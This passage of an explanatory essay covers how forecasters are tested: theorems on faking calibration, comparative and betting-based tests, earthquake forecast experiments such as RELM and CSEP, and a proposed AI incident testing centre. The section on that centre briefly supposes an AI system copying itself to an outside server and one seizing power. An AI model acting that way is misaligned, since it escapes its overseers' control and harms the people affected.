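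The test works because Alice can learn both the coin's bias and Bob's claimed distribution exactly from the infinite record. The long-run frequency gives her the bias, and Bob's forecasts give her the distribution, since two different distributions can't produce the same forecasts throughout the same record. She can then check the bias against the distribution. With a long but finite record, she can estimate the bias as accurately as she likes, but that isn't enough for the test to work.

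Even a finite test can work under a stronger assumption. If Alice knows that Nature is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, she can make Bob name the bias at the start and reject him if the share of heads in 1,000 tosses differs from it by more than five percentage points. A guess would fail for most possible biases. The minimax argument doesn't apply here because a random choice between two coins with different biases doesn't behave like any single coin. But as Olszewski and Sandroni point out, Alice could then learn the probabilities from the data and wouldn't need Bob.

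Olszewski and Sandroni show that their theorem still holds when the probability in every period lies within a known range, such as 0 to 1%. Assuming that a rare event always has a low probability therefore doesn't help a test expose a forecaster who knows nothing.

A test's failure to expose Bob matters less when he can learn. In an exchangeable process, someone who starts by treating every bias as equally likely will eventually make almost the same forecasts as a true expert. After 70 wet days in 100, for example, that person would forecast a 69.6% chance of rain. Sandroni and Shmaya contrast this with the case where the process could be anything. No forecaster can learn to track every possible process, yet Bob can still pass any prequential test that is fair to experts.

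### How hard it is to cheat

A proof that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test doesn't necessarily show how to pass it. Shmaya notes that the proof for infinite tests is not constructive. For calibration tests, however, *Expressible inspections* (2013) reports that researchers have found efficient cheating algorithms. At the time, it was unclear whether efficient algorithms could beat a much wider class of tests.

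Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, show that passing a test without any knowledge can require enormous computing power. In one of their tests, Alice reads the sequence of outcomes as a code for a large number followed by its prime factors. If the factors are correct, she rejects Bob unless he gave them a reasonable probability after seeing the number. A true expert rarely fails. But if Bob could pass on every sequence, anyone could use his forecasts to factor large numbers quickly, which Fortnow and Vohra thought was probably impossible. A second test would require him to solve an even harder class of problems. These tests show that the impossibility theorems depend on giving Bob unlimited computing power, but the tests are too artificial to use for judging forecasts of rain or AI progress.

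Bob also needs to know the test. If Alice picks one at random, he can still cheat as long as he knows the odds of her picking each test. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy lets him pass every fair, future-independent test. Organisers could therefore keep their test secret until the end, although forecasters would then have no assurance that the scoring rewards honesty.

The theorems are a serious practical objection to relying on calibration alone, because a computer program that knows nothing about the subject can be well calibrated. They are a weaker objection to tests that nobody knows a workable way to cheat. They also don't imply that a forecaster who passes is probably a fraud, because they don't show how many people cheat.

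### Forecasts for histories that never happened

The theorems no longer apply if Alice gives up the prequential principle. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) require Bob to submit a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. Alice then lists infinite sequences so that every possible finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. For each listed sequence, she marks all the sequences that match it up to some date. She sets these dates late enough that, under Bob's theory, the probability that the actual sequence is marked but not on the list is tiny. She repeats this with later and later dates, and rejects Bob if the actual sequence is not on her list but is marked every time.

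If Bob's theory is right, the probability of rejection is zero. But however he randomises, there are sequences on which he is certain to fail. The size of the marked regions depends on the probabilities his theory assigns to histories that never happened, and a prequential test would not use those probabilities.

This protection would require Bob to supply 1,048,575 forecasts for just 20 yes-or-no events. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that the test can catch an ignorant forecaster, not that it is likely to, and they do not confidently recommend using it. Alice also can't count on an answer by any particular date. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that if Bob can announce any theory he likes, he can avoid being discredited for any given number of periods, whichever fair test Alice uses.

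### Bringing in a second forecaster

Comparing Bob with another forecaster is more practical than testing him alone. Suppose that each morning a hidden coin toss determines whether the chance of rain is 30% or 70%. Carol sees the coin and forecasts accordingly, while Bob says 50% every day. Testing Bob alone can't show that his forecasts are wrong, because the chance of rain really is 50% for anyone who can't see the coin. But Carol's log score is better than his by an average of 0.082 nats a day, so after about 36 days the likelihood ratio will typically favour her by 20 to 1.

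Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that a simple test of this kind can identify which of two experts is informed. The test needs no prior knowledge of the true probabilities and no forecasts for histories that never happened. With only one expert, a random choice between 30% and 70% is equivalent to a 50% chance. When a second expert knows which was chosen, the two are no longer equivalent, and the impossibility result no longer holds.

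Sometimes the test can't separate the two experts, but then the difference between them matters less. Suppose the coin decides between 30% and 70% once, for all days, and Bob knows this but, unlike Carol, hasn't seen the result. He starts at 50% and updates his forecast as the days pass. Because he considers both possibilities equally likely at the start, he always gives the actual record at least half the probability that Carol gives it. Her lead can never exceed 2 to 1, and their forecasts soon become nearly identical. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, prove that a test which never picks the wrong expert must sometimes stay undecided in cases like this.

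Kavaler and Smorodinsky describe another comparative test, which Feinberg and Stewart call cross-calibration. It checks how often it rains on days with each combination of forecasts. With a new coin toss every day, Bob's 50% would look calibrated across all days, but it would rain on about 70% of the days when he said 50% and Carol said 70%. Carol would be calibrated for every combination.

A comparison helps only if one of the forecasters knows something. If neither does, the winner may just be less ignorant or luckier. When no second expert is available, Alice can compare a forecaster's predictions with her own beliefs about the process. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that a likelihood test can then separate informed from uninformed experts, with high probability according to those beliefs. But the test rejects real experts when Alice would quickly have learned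 the true probabilities herself. Seismologists also compare rival models, usually without assuming that any is exactly right.

### Keeping a running comparison

Standard methods for comparing two forecasters often assume that their score differences come from a stationary process. This assumption is hard to justify for baseball or AI, and Choe and Ramdas avoid it in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*.

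Their method is easiest to understand as a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the first forecaster is better. A simple version for Brier scores gives the gambler's wealth after t questions as:

```
W(t) = exp(λ × L(t) − λ²t/2)
```

Here L(t) is the first forecaster's total lead in Brier score, and λ is a positive number, fixed in advance, that controls the size of the bets. If the first forecaster is never truly ahead on average, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the first forecaster has been better at least part of the time. The test can be slow because it makes so few assumptions. With a steady lead of 0.05 per question and the best choice of λ, the gambler needs about 2,400 questions to reach $20. Choe and Ramdas speed up the test by replacing λ²t/2 with a term that depends on how much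 the score differences have varied.

The method doesn't need stationarity because it separates luck from skill one question at a time. On each question, the score difference equals its expected value, given the true probability, plus an error that averages zero. The errors average zero even if the true probabilities drift, jump or react to the forecasts.

Choe and Ramdas applied their full method to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Bookmakers' odds beat the forecasts of the statistics site FiveThirtyEight by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in average Brier score, at 95% confidence. The gambler's $1 grew to $2,979. They also ran K29, an algorithm designed to produce calibrated forecasts, on each team's results and rescaled its forecasts so that the two teams' chances added up to 100%. K29 trailed the bookmakers by between 0.009 and 0.014. A forecaster who said 50% for every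 game trailed by between 0.007 and 0.011, so K29's estimated score was no better than that of someone who knew nothing about baseball. Bob can easily fake calibration, but doing so doesn't help him much against an informed rival when Alice uses a proper score.

This method compares forecasters' average performance on the questions already answered, so the winner may have been worse on some kinds of question. A forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days would rightly lose, even though Alice should prefer that forecaster on Sundays.

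The verdict also doesn't show who will do better on the next question, because the method makes no assumptions about how the future relates to the past. In one of Choe and Ramdas's simulations, the true probabilities changed abruptly. One forecaster had the better average score between rounds 2,000 and 6,000, and the other had it from then until the simulation ended at round 10,000. The change was milder with real rain forecasts for Brussels. By 2012, the evidence favoured one statistical method over a rival. From late 2012 to late 2015 it no longer did, and from 2016 it favoured the first method again. Choosing a method in 2012 because of its record would have required the extra assumption that its lead would last.

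## How seismologists test earthquake forecasts, and what the tests have found

In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh predicted with 95% confidence that a moderate earthquake would strike near Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, between 1985 and 1993. A history published by the US Geological Survey (USGS) traces the prediction to a 1979 model in which earthquakes of similar size break the same part of the fault about every 22 years. The last one had struck in 1966, so the next was due around 1988. A national panel of experts endorsed the method in 1984, but the earthquake didn't come until 2004.

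The miss was fairly strong evidence against the 95% forecast. Suppose a rival forecaster had assumed that earthquakes struck Parkfield at random, at the same average rate of one every 22 years. The rival would have given a 66% chance of no earthquake in the nine-year window, while Bakun and Lindh gave a 5% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.66/0.05, or about 13 to 1 in the rival's favour.

But the miss could not show what was wrong with the model. Earthquakes might strike Parkfield at random, or regularly but with more variation than Bakun and Lindh allowed. The earlier ones came in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, so the gaps ranged from 12 to 32 years. A window based on that variation would have extended about 14 years on either side of 1988, and even that would have ended in 2002. The model may also have been right, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one in twenty such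 windows.

The 2004 earthquake did not settle the matter either. It had about the predicted size and location, but CISN, California's seismic network, notes that it ruptured in the opposite direction from the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes each followed a magnitude 5 foreshock by 17 minutes, while the 2004 earthquake had no foreshocks. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that it did not satisfy the prediction, even belatedly, and that a simple model without regular cycles would also have led people to expect it. They add that the prediction was too vague in several respects, and that later versions of the model are harder to refute because they have more adjustable parameters.

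Seismologists had surrounded Parkfield with instruments, so they could also check whether warning signs preceded the earthquake. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues concluded in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) that the lack of obvious precursors showed reliable short-term prediction was not yet possible. This single case was enough to refute the claim that such earthquakes always have obvious precursors.

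### From an argument to an experiment

A disagreement about a different forecast led to a better kind of test. *Evaluating the RELM Test Results* (Sachs, Lee et al., 2012) describes a map of "hot spots" in California where earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more were likely between 2000 and 2010. By 2005, 16 of the 18 earthquakes of that size had occurred in hot spots. Critics asked whether extrapolating the rate of small earthquakes would have done as well, and studies reached different conclusions. The disagreement could continue because people were comparing methods on earthquakes they already knew about.

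The Southern California Earthquake Center therefore sponsored a contest, the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models experiment (RELM). According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), its organisers encouraged groups to submit differing models rather than trying to agree on a single best one, hoping to learn more from the competition. They also had no accepted baseline for every model to beat, so *Earthquake likelihood model testing*, which set out the method, proposed testing the models against one another in a standard format.

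RELM's successor, CSEP, began in California in 2007. By 2018 it had four testing centres on four continents, according to Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*. Michael and Werner (2018), in *Preface to the Focus Section on the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, counted more than 400 models and versions under evaluation.

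### What the forecasters had to submit

RELM covered California and a strip around it from 2006 through 2010. The organisers divided the region into 7,682 cells, each about 10 kilometres across, and divided each cell into 41 magnitude bins. A group that covered the whole region submitted the number of earthquakes it expected in each of the 314,962 bins over the five years, and nearly all of these numbers were tiny fractions.

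The organisers set the minimum magnitude at 4.95 because they expected at least 20 earthquakes that large in five years. They expected only about two of magnitude 6 or more, too few to compare the models.

Researchers had to submit all their forecasts before the test period began. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, distinguish this from "pseudo-prospective" testing, in which researchers build a model using only data from before some past date and then test it on what followed. In a pseudo-prospective test, the researchers already know what followed, and this can influence their choices even if they try to ignore it.

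The organisers also named in advance the catalogue they would use to establish which earthquakes had happened, where, and how large they were. An independent network of seismic stations produces it, so no forecaster could argue afterwards that a magnitude 4.9 was really a 5.0. Agencies sometimes revise their catalogues, so the testing centres keep the original data for each experiment so that anyone can repeat it.

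The statistical tests were public beforehand too, although CSEP has changed some of them since. CSEP also stores the forecasts, so researchers can rerun an old experiment with new tests, as *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) explains. This is useful, but it brings back some of the freedom the design was meant to remove, because researchers can choose a new test after seeing which forecasts did best under the old one.

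### How the scoring works

CSEP's standard tests assume that the number of earthquakes in each bin follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If a forecast gives an expected number λ, the probability of observing ω earthquakes is:

```
P(ω | λ) = λ^ω × e^(−λ) / ω!
```

Taking logarithms and adding up all the bins gives the joint log-likelihood:

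```
L = Σ [ −λ + ω ln λ − ln(ω!) ]
```

This is the log score applied to counts. A forecaster who expects 0.001 earthquakes in a bin loses 0.001 points if the bin stays empty and 6.9 points if one earthquake happens there, because ln 0.001 is −6.9. Forecasters who raise their numbers everywhere lose less when an earthquake happens, but slightly more in every empty bin.

The number test compares only the total number of earthquakes forecast with the total observed. Suppose a forecast predicted a total of 20 earthquakes for the RELM experiment, during which 31 occurred. A Poisson distribution with an average of 20 gives a probability of about 1.4% to 31 or more earthquakes. This is below the 2.5% that the test allows in each tail, so the forecast fails.

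That failure may be unfair, because earthquakes trigger other earthquakes. Eight of the 31 were aftershocks of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2010, and eight more belonged to an earlier swarm nearby. Counts of clustered events vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. In *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022) estimated from records since 1932 that the number of earthquakes per decade has a variance of about 314. Under a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the average, which would be 40 here. They ran a second number test with a negative binomial distribution, whose spread can be set separately from its average. If five-year counts have half the ten-year variance, the probability of 31 or more earthquakes under this distribution is about 18%, and the forecast of 20 passes easily.

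The spatial test checks how well a forecast predicted where earthquakes happened. Researchers first rescale the forecast so that its total matches the observed number. They then simulate 10,000 catalogues from it and calculate the log-likelihood of each. The forecast fails if the real catalogue has a lower log-likelihood than 95% of the simulated ones. Clustered earthquakes are a problem for this test too. In 2016, three earthquakes struck one cell near Hawthorne, Nevada, within a day, and that cell alone lowered the leading forecast's score by about 20 points. Bayona and colleagues' alternative version is based only on whether each cell had any earthquakes, which reduced the loss to about 6 points.

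To compare two forecasts A and B, CSEP calculates the information gain per earthquake:

```
G = (1/N) × Σ ln(λ_A / λ_B) − (Λ_A − Λ_B) / N
```

The sum runs over the N observed earthquakes, and each λ is the forecast rate in the bin where that earthquake occurred. Λ is the total number of earthquakes a forecast predicts, so the second term lowers G when A predicts more earthquakes overall than B. G is the difference between the two joint log-likelihoods divided by N. If the totals are equal, a gain of 1 means that A's rates were typically about 2.7 times B's in the bins where earthquakes occurred.

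### The first five years

Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson won the RELM experiment with a forecast based on the simple assumption that larger earthquakes would occur where small ones had. They took the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981 and blurred them into a smooth map, with less blurring where the data were dense. Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, compared 17 forecasts and found this one the best, with or without aftershocks. It beat forecasts that drew on fault maps, satellite measurements of ground movement and simulated faults.

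Sachs and colleagues examined five forecasts that covered the whole region. The 31 earthquakes fell in 22 of the 7,682 cells, so they rescaled each forecast's expected numbers to add up to 22 across all cells, then looked at the values in those 22 cells. A forecast that spread the risk evenly would have a value of 0.003 in every cell. The last column of the table, calculated from the values they list, shows how far each forecast's total log score falls below the best one.

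| Forecast | Cells where it scored highest | Average score | Log-score deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmstetter (smoothed small earthquakes) | 4 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Ebel (past rate of larger earthquakes) | 1 | 0.015 | 8.9 |
| Holliday (hot spots) | 8 | 0.024 | 9.0 |
| Bird and Liu (movement of the Earth's crust) | 3 | 0.015 | 11.7 |
| Wiemer and Schorlemmer (local mix of magnitudes) | 6 | 0.027 | 14.9 |
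| Even spread | 0 | 0.003 | 36.8 |

All five were much better than an even spread, and the best was about ten times better on average. This shows skill, but 0.028 is still low for a cell where an earthquake happened.

The ranking depends heavily on which score is used. The hot-spot forecast had the highest value in twice as many cells as the winner, but it did much worse in a few places outside its hot spots. Wiemer and Schorlemmer's forecast nearly matched the winner on average score but came last of the five on log score. Most of that deficit comes from one magnitude 5.0 earthquake off northern California in June 2007, in a cell where their value was 0.00000016 and Helmstetter's was 0.0023, a likelihood ratio of about 14,500 to 1. This seems a fair penalty for treating an earthquake as practically impossible, but with only 22 cells in the test, a single cell can decide the ranking.

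Strader and colleagues then tested the same forecasts, unchanged, on the following five years. They counted main shocks but not aftershocks, and found 17 in the first period and 12 in the second. Four forecasts predicted too many main shocks for the first period, and eleven, including Helmstetter's, predicted too many for the second. Two official USGS models passed the number test in both periods, but predicted too few main shocks when Strader and colleagues checked them against the 40 years from 1967. A model can therefore pass two five-year tests in a row with the wrong long-term rate.

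### Models that looked better in hindsight

After RELM ended, researchers tried to improve Helmstetter's map by combining it with others. They multiplied its expected earthquake numbers by a factor that was larger where a second map showed high risk, and tuned the factor's strength to fit the 31 earthquakes of 2006–2010. Several of these hybrids fitted those earthquakes clearly better than Helmstetter's map alone, even after a standard statistical penalty for the extra parameters.

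The researchers submitted 16 hybrids to CSEP. Bayona and colleagues tested them on the 40 earthquakes of 2011–2020, which nobody had used to build them. No hybrid was significantly more informative than Helmstetter's map. The table gives the approximate information gain per earthquake over that map for the three most promising additions.

| Second map | 2006–2010, used for fitting | 2011–2020, prospective |
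|---|---|---|
| Movement of the Earth's crust (Bird and Liu) | +0.25 | −0.42 |
| Hot spots (Holliday) | +0.25 | −0.71 |
| Strain in the ground, southern California only (Shen) | +0.5 | −0.68 |

A gain of −0.7 per earthquake is large, because it means giving the observed earthquakes about half the probability that the plain map gave them. Bayona and colleagues think the most likely cause is that 31 earthquakes were too few to estimate the hybrids' parameters reliably. Multiplying maps also lowers the combined forecast wherever the second map has a low value, and some of the later earthquakes struck in such places. No large earthquakes occurred on California's major known faults during the decade, which may also have favoured a map that ignores faults. If so, the hybrids might do better in a different decade.

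Every forecast in the study, including Helmstetter's winning one, predicted too many earthquakes under the Poisson test. California had 83 earthquakes above the threshold in the 1990s, 53 in the 2000s and 40 in the 2010s. Helmstetter's forecast also failed the spatial test, which checks where earthquakes happen, even in the version that is less sensitive to clusters.

Multiplying forecast maps together has worked when more data were available. A global model called GEAR1 multiplies a map based on past earthquakes by one based on how fast the ground is deforming. Its developers fitted it to 1,085 earthquakes, about 35 times as many as were used for the Californian hybrids. After 651 more earthquakes, it was still more accurate than either map alone.

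### Local knowledge against a global model

In *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?*, Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2023) compared the global model GEAR1 with 19 regional models on earthquakes from 2014 to 2021. There were 38 in California, 47 in New Zealand and 11 in Italy. GEAR1 ranked second in California, scoring about 1.0 per earthquake less than Helmstetter's map. It ranked first in New Zealand, scoring about 0.5 per earthquake more than the country's 2002 national hazard model, and third in Italy.

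Some of GEAR1's advantages had little to do with being global. Its data ran to 2013, while the New Zealand models used data up to 2006 at the latest and so missed a 2013 sequence near where several later earthquakes struck. How widely a model spread the risk also mattered, and models that spread it too evenly or concentrated it in too few places did poorly.

Such results can be unstable, as the Italian ranking shows. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) reports that CSEP launched its Italian experiment in August 2009 with 18 five-year and ten-year forecasts. Three models ranked highest in an evaluation of the first five years, but none of them was among the best in 2014–2021. Bayona and colleagues attribute this mainly to a 2012 sequence in the Emilia region, which produced 11 earthquakes above the threshold during the first period.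 The whole country had the same number in the next eight years, but the 11 Emilia earthquakes were far from independent of one another.

### Fifty thousand next-day forecasts

Researchers can collect results faster by forecasting smaller earthquakes over shorter periods. From August 2007 to August 2018, CSEP issued new forecasts for California every midnight, covering earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more in the next 24 hours. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Nine research groups from five countries submitted code, which CSEP's staff installed, checked and ran without the modellers' involvement. Every model received the same earthquake data up to the midnight of each forecast. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so nobody could adjust a model in response to its results.

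Most of the models assume that each earthquake raises the chance of others nearby and that this effect fades over the following days and weeks. The best-known family, ETAS, adds these effects from all past earthquakes to a constant or slowly varying background rate. National agencies use similar models to inform the public after large earthquakes.

*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results of 27 models, which had made 51,625 forecasts. There were 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or higher. The main analysis covers the 21 models that forecast earthquakes down to that magnitude. The other six forecast only larger ones.

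Fifteen of the 21 models matched the locations of the earthquakes. Only two passed a test of the total number that assumed a Poisson distribution, but 20 passed when the test assumed a negative binomial distribution. The second test is more realistic because it allows for clustering, but passing it is not very impressive, since one model passed despite overestimating the number of earthquakes by about 44%. The percentage errors are more informative. Nine models came within 20% of the observed total, and the best, STEPJAVA, predicted 254 earthquakes in its region, where 246 occurred.

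The models were much better at forecasting aftershocks than the large earthquakes that preceded them. Bayona and colleagues found that every available model predicted too few earthquakes on the day of the largest shock in each of four major sequences. This is unsurprising, because each forecast was fixed at midnight and most large earthquakes come without a clear build-up. In the two weeks after three of these shocks, over 80% of the models forecast daily numbers consistent with those observed. After the fourth, the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2010, the models took longer to match the observed numbers.

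The models' gain over Helmstetter's unchanging map depended on which earthquakes occurred in each period. The comparison used a version of information gain that counts each cell with earthquakes once. From January 2009 to September 2010, which included two of the major sequences, the two best models gained about 5.85 per active cell, meaning they gave those cells roughly 350 times as much probability as the map did. From July to October 2012, when a swarm struck near Brawley in southern California, no model was significantly better than the map. A swarm has no single main shock, and its activity doesn't fade in the regular way the models assume.

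Researchers have also used the database to find out which changes improve a model. Two of the ETAS models differ only in how finely they smooth the map of background activity, and the one with the finer map did significantly better over three and a half years. Models calibrated on smaller earthquakes slightly outperformed their counterparts, and newer models generally outperformed older ones.

Freezing the code also preserved mistakes. One model that forecast larger earthquakes produced a rate more than 4,000 times the rate its designers had published, and Bayona and colleagues recommend reviewing the code. The score is correct for the program that ran, but we can probably learn little from it about the designers' theory.

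Researchers can now compare new models with the old forecasts immediately. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (2026), Serafini, Bayona and colleagues report that a newer model combining ETAS with fault information beat the older ones in most periods, but not during swarms. This evidence is weaker than the original experiment's because researchers already knew which earthquakes had happened.

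### Why small earthquakes help, and where they stop helping

Earthquake forecasting has an advantage that most forecasting of disasters lacks, which is a law connecting small events with large ones. The Gutenberg–Richter law says that the number N of earthquakes at or above magnitude M in a region is given by:

```
log₁₀ N = a − bM
```

The constant a depends on how active the region is. Sachs and colleagues put b between 0.8 and 1.1 almost everywhere. If b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A forecaster can then estimate the rate of large earthquakes in a place from the many small ones there. Helmstetter's map uses this method.

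The law fit the two Californian test periods well. Together they had 71 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. With b equal to 1, about 7 of them should have reached 5.95, and 7 did. About 0.7 should have reached 6.95, and 2 did. The chance of 2 or more was 16% under the law.

The same law shows how little the tests reveal about the largest earthquakes. Starting from the 597 earthquakes in the next-day experiment, the expected number at magnitude 7 or more is:

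```
597 × 10^−(7.00 − 3.95) = 597 × 10^−3.05 ≈ 0.53
```

Eleven years of testing included nearly 600 earthquakes, and the expected number of the size people most want to know about was therefore about 0.5. One occurred. It takes about three to tell a good forecast from one that is wrong by a factor of three, and the table shows how long it would take for that many to occur in California.

| Magnitude at least | Expected in the 11 years | Time to expect three |
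|---|---|---|
| 3.95 | 597 | 3 weeks |
| 4.95 | 60 | 7 months |
| 5.95 | 6 | 6 years |
| 6.95 | 0.6 | 56 years |
| 7.95 | 0.06 | 560 years |

Forecasts of the largest earthquakes therefore rest mainly on the Gutenberg-Richter law and much less on direct tests. Over three units of magnitude, small changes in the law's b-value greatly change the expected number of earthquakes. The expected number at magnitude 7 or more is 2.2 if b is 0.8, and 0.26 if b is 1.1.

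CSEP's tests provide little evidence about whether the law holds for the largest earthquakes. Bayona and colleagues left the magnitude test out of their 2022 study of hybrids because every model used the same law, which made the results uninformative. In the next-day experiment, STEPJAVA departed from the law by predicting extra earthquakes between magnitude 6 and 7, and it failed one of the two magnitude tests. Its region had no earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more while it was running, so this is only weak evidence against its prediction of extra earthquakes. Seismologists who believe in characteristic earthquakes, as at Parkfield, think that some faults produce large earthquakes of a typical size more often than the law predicts from the number of small ones. Local tests will take decades to settle that disagreement.

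Seismologists can test forecasts faster by using earthquakes from around the world, where those of magnitude 7 or more occur about 15 times a year. This works only if what they learn from faults in Japan and Chile also applies to California. Evidence from GEAR1 suggests that it does, at least for moderate earthquakes.

### What a testing centre for AI forecasts would need

Much of CSEP's procedure would be easy to copy for AI. Forecasters could submit the number of AI incidents they expect over the next year in each country, industry and range of severity. An independent body could store the forecasts, publish the scoring rules and count the incidents. The AI Futures Project's yearly survey already works similarly, although its questions cover progress and public opinion more than harm.

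An agreed catalogue of AI incidents would be harder to produce. Seismometers record earthquakes whether or not they are newsworthy, but public collections of AI harms, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, rely largely on news reports. Their counts can rise because journalists are paying more attention, and they will miss failures that companies don't disclose. Forecasters would therefore have to predict press coverage as well as incidents.

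Even seismic catalogues miss many smaller earthquakes in the first days after a large one, because its shaking hides them. This may be why the Italian agency's models appeared to underestimate the aftershocks of the 2016 earthquakes in central Italy. Seismologists can estimate how many they missed because they know what size of earthquake their instruments can detect. An AI catalogue would need something similar, such as a legal duty to report every incident above a fixed level of harm, with audits to see how many go unreported.

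A centre would also need a scale of severity. It could begin with deaths and financial losses, which are measurable. But these leave out some of the events that matter most to people who fear an AI takeover, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside server without causing any damage.

The largest gap is that AI incidents have no known counterpart to the Gutenberg–Richter law. Nobody has shown that the number of minor AI incidents predicts the number of catastrophes. The two could have different causes. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice has made an error, while a system that seizes power would have to be competent, so better engineering could make the first rarer and the second more likely. Even if AI incidents did follow such a law, forecasters would have to extrapolate it much further than seismologists do. Suppose a catastrophe is a million times larger than the incidents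 in the catalogue, or six steps on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. Raising b from 0.8 to 1.1 would then lower the estimated rate of catastrophes by a factor of about 63.

An AI centre would also have few independent regions to compare, and only one for forecasts of a global takeover. An earthquake in New Zealand has almost no effect on Italy, but AI incidents in the two countries may come from the same model, and a single faulty update could cause hundreds of them in a day. A centre could treat these as one cluster, as the newer earthquake tests do within a cell, but the number of separate events might then be small.

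A centre could still test forecasts of moderate incidents, starting with whether anyone can beat a simple benchmark, such as last year's count in each category. Helmstetter's map is not much more sophisticated than that, and it outperformed most of the experts' more elaborate models for fifteen years. If AI forecasters could not beat the benchmark on events that happen every month, their forecasts of much rarer ones would deserve less trust. Beating it would be good evidence that they can forecast moderate incidents, but whether that skill extended to catastrophes would depend on how the two are related, which nobody has yet measured.

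## Pooling many forecasts of unlikely events

Nobody can judge a single 3% forecast by its outcome, but 200 such forecasts are easier to judge because about six of the events should happen if the forecasts are calibrated. Researchers who pool forecasts add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that occurred. Seismologists do much the same with earthquake forecasts for thousands of map cells, but a pool can also combine very different events, such as coups, bankruptcies and product launches.

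Suppose fourteen of the 200 events happen. If each had a true probability of 3% and the outcomes were independent, the number of events would average 6, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 2.4. Fourteen is 3.3 standard deviations above the average. The chance of fourteen or more is about 0.3% (the Poisson approximation gives 0.4%), so the events were probably more likely than the forecaster thought. The outcomes would be nearly 50 times as likely under a rival's forecast of 6% for each event as under the forecast of 3%.

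A good result is only limited evidence that the forecasts were accurate. If exactly six of the 200 events happen, their average probability could still plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The events could also have had different probabilities, since 100 events at 1% and 100 at 5% would also produce six on average.

### When the outcomes are related

The 0.3% figure depends on the outcomes being independent. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is:

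```
n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]
```

A correlation of only 0.05 greatly increases the variance of the total, because 200 forecasts form 19,900 pairs and the small correlations add up. For any one pair, this correlation means that if one 3% event happens, the probability of the other rises to about 8%. The term in square brackets is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the variance grows about elevenfold and the standard deviation rises from 2.4 to 8.0. Fourteen events are then only one standard deviation above the expected six.

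Dividing n by the term in square brackets gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information. Here it is about 18. With 18 independent 3% forecasts, we would expect only about half an event, but it takes about three events to tell a good forecast from one that is wrong by a factor of three.

| Correlation between each pair | Chance of an event if another happens | Standard deviation of the total | Effective sample size of 200 forecasts | Limit, however many forecasts |
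|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2.4 | 200 | none |
| 0.01 | 4% | 4.2 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 8.0 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 22% | 15.4 | 5 | 5 |

The last column shows that collecting more forecasts of the same kind soon stops helping. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.05, a million forecasts would carry no more information than 20 independent ones.

Correlation between outcomes also makes a record with no events weaker evidence that the risks were low. In the beta-binomial model, a standard way to represent such correlation, the chance of fourteen or more events is about 14%, and the chance of none is 24%, compared with 0.2% if the outcomes were independent. If one underlying cause could set off many of the events, a forecaster might be right to say 3% every time and still see none of them happen.

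Correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when only some pairs of forecasts are related. If 200 forecasts fall into ten unrelated groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective sample size is about 19. AI questions easily form such groups. Whether a test score passes some threshold, whether a company's revenue doubles and whether a profession starts losing jobs may all depend on how good the next generation of models is.

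Organisers can reduce the problem of correlated outcomes by spreading questions out over time. If each forecast is made after the earlier questions have resolved, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will have taken those results into account, so the differences between their forecasts and the outcomes will be uncorrelated. Two hundred questions asked one after another therefore provide more evidence about a forecaster's accuracy than 200 open at the same time, but they take much longer to resolve.

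### A million contracts

Prediction markets provide the largest pools. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 3 cents as a probability of 3%. *The knowability of the future*, by the psychologist Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University, compares forecasts with outcomes on the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and on the forecasting site Metaculus. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) gives the number of forecasts as 1,014,122. The forecasts cover ten years and twelve domains, with horizons from a few hours to several years.

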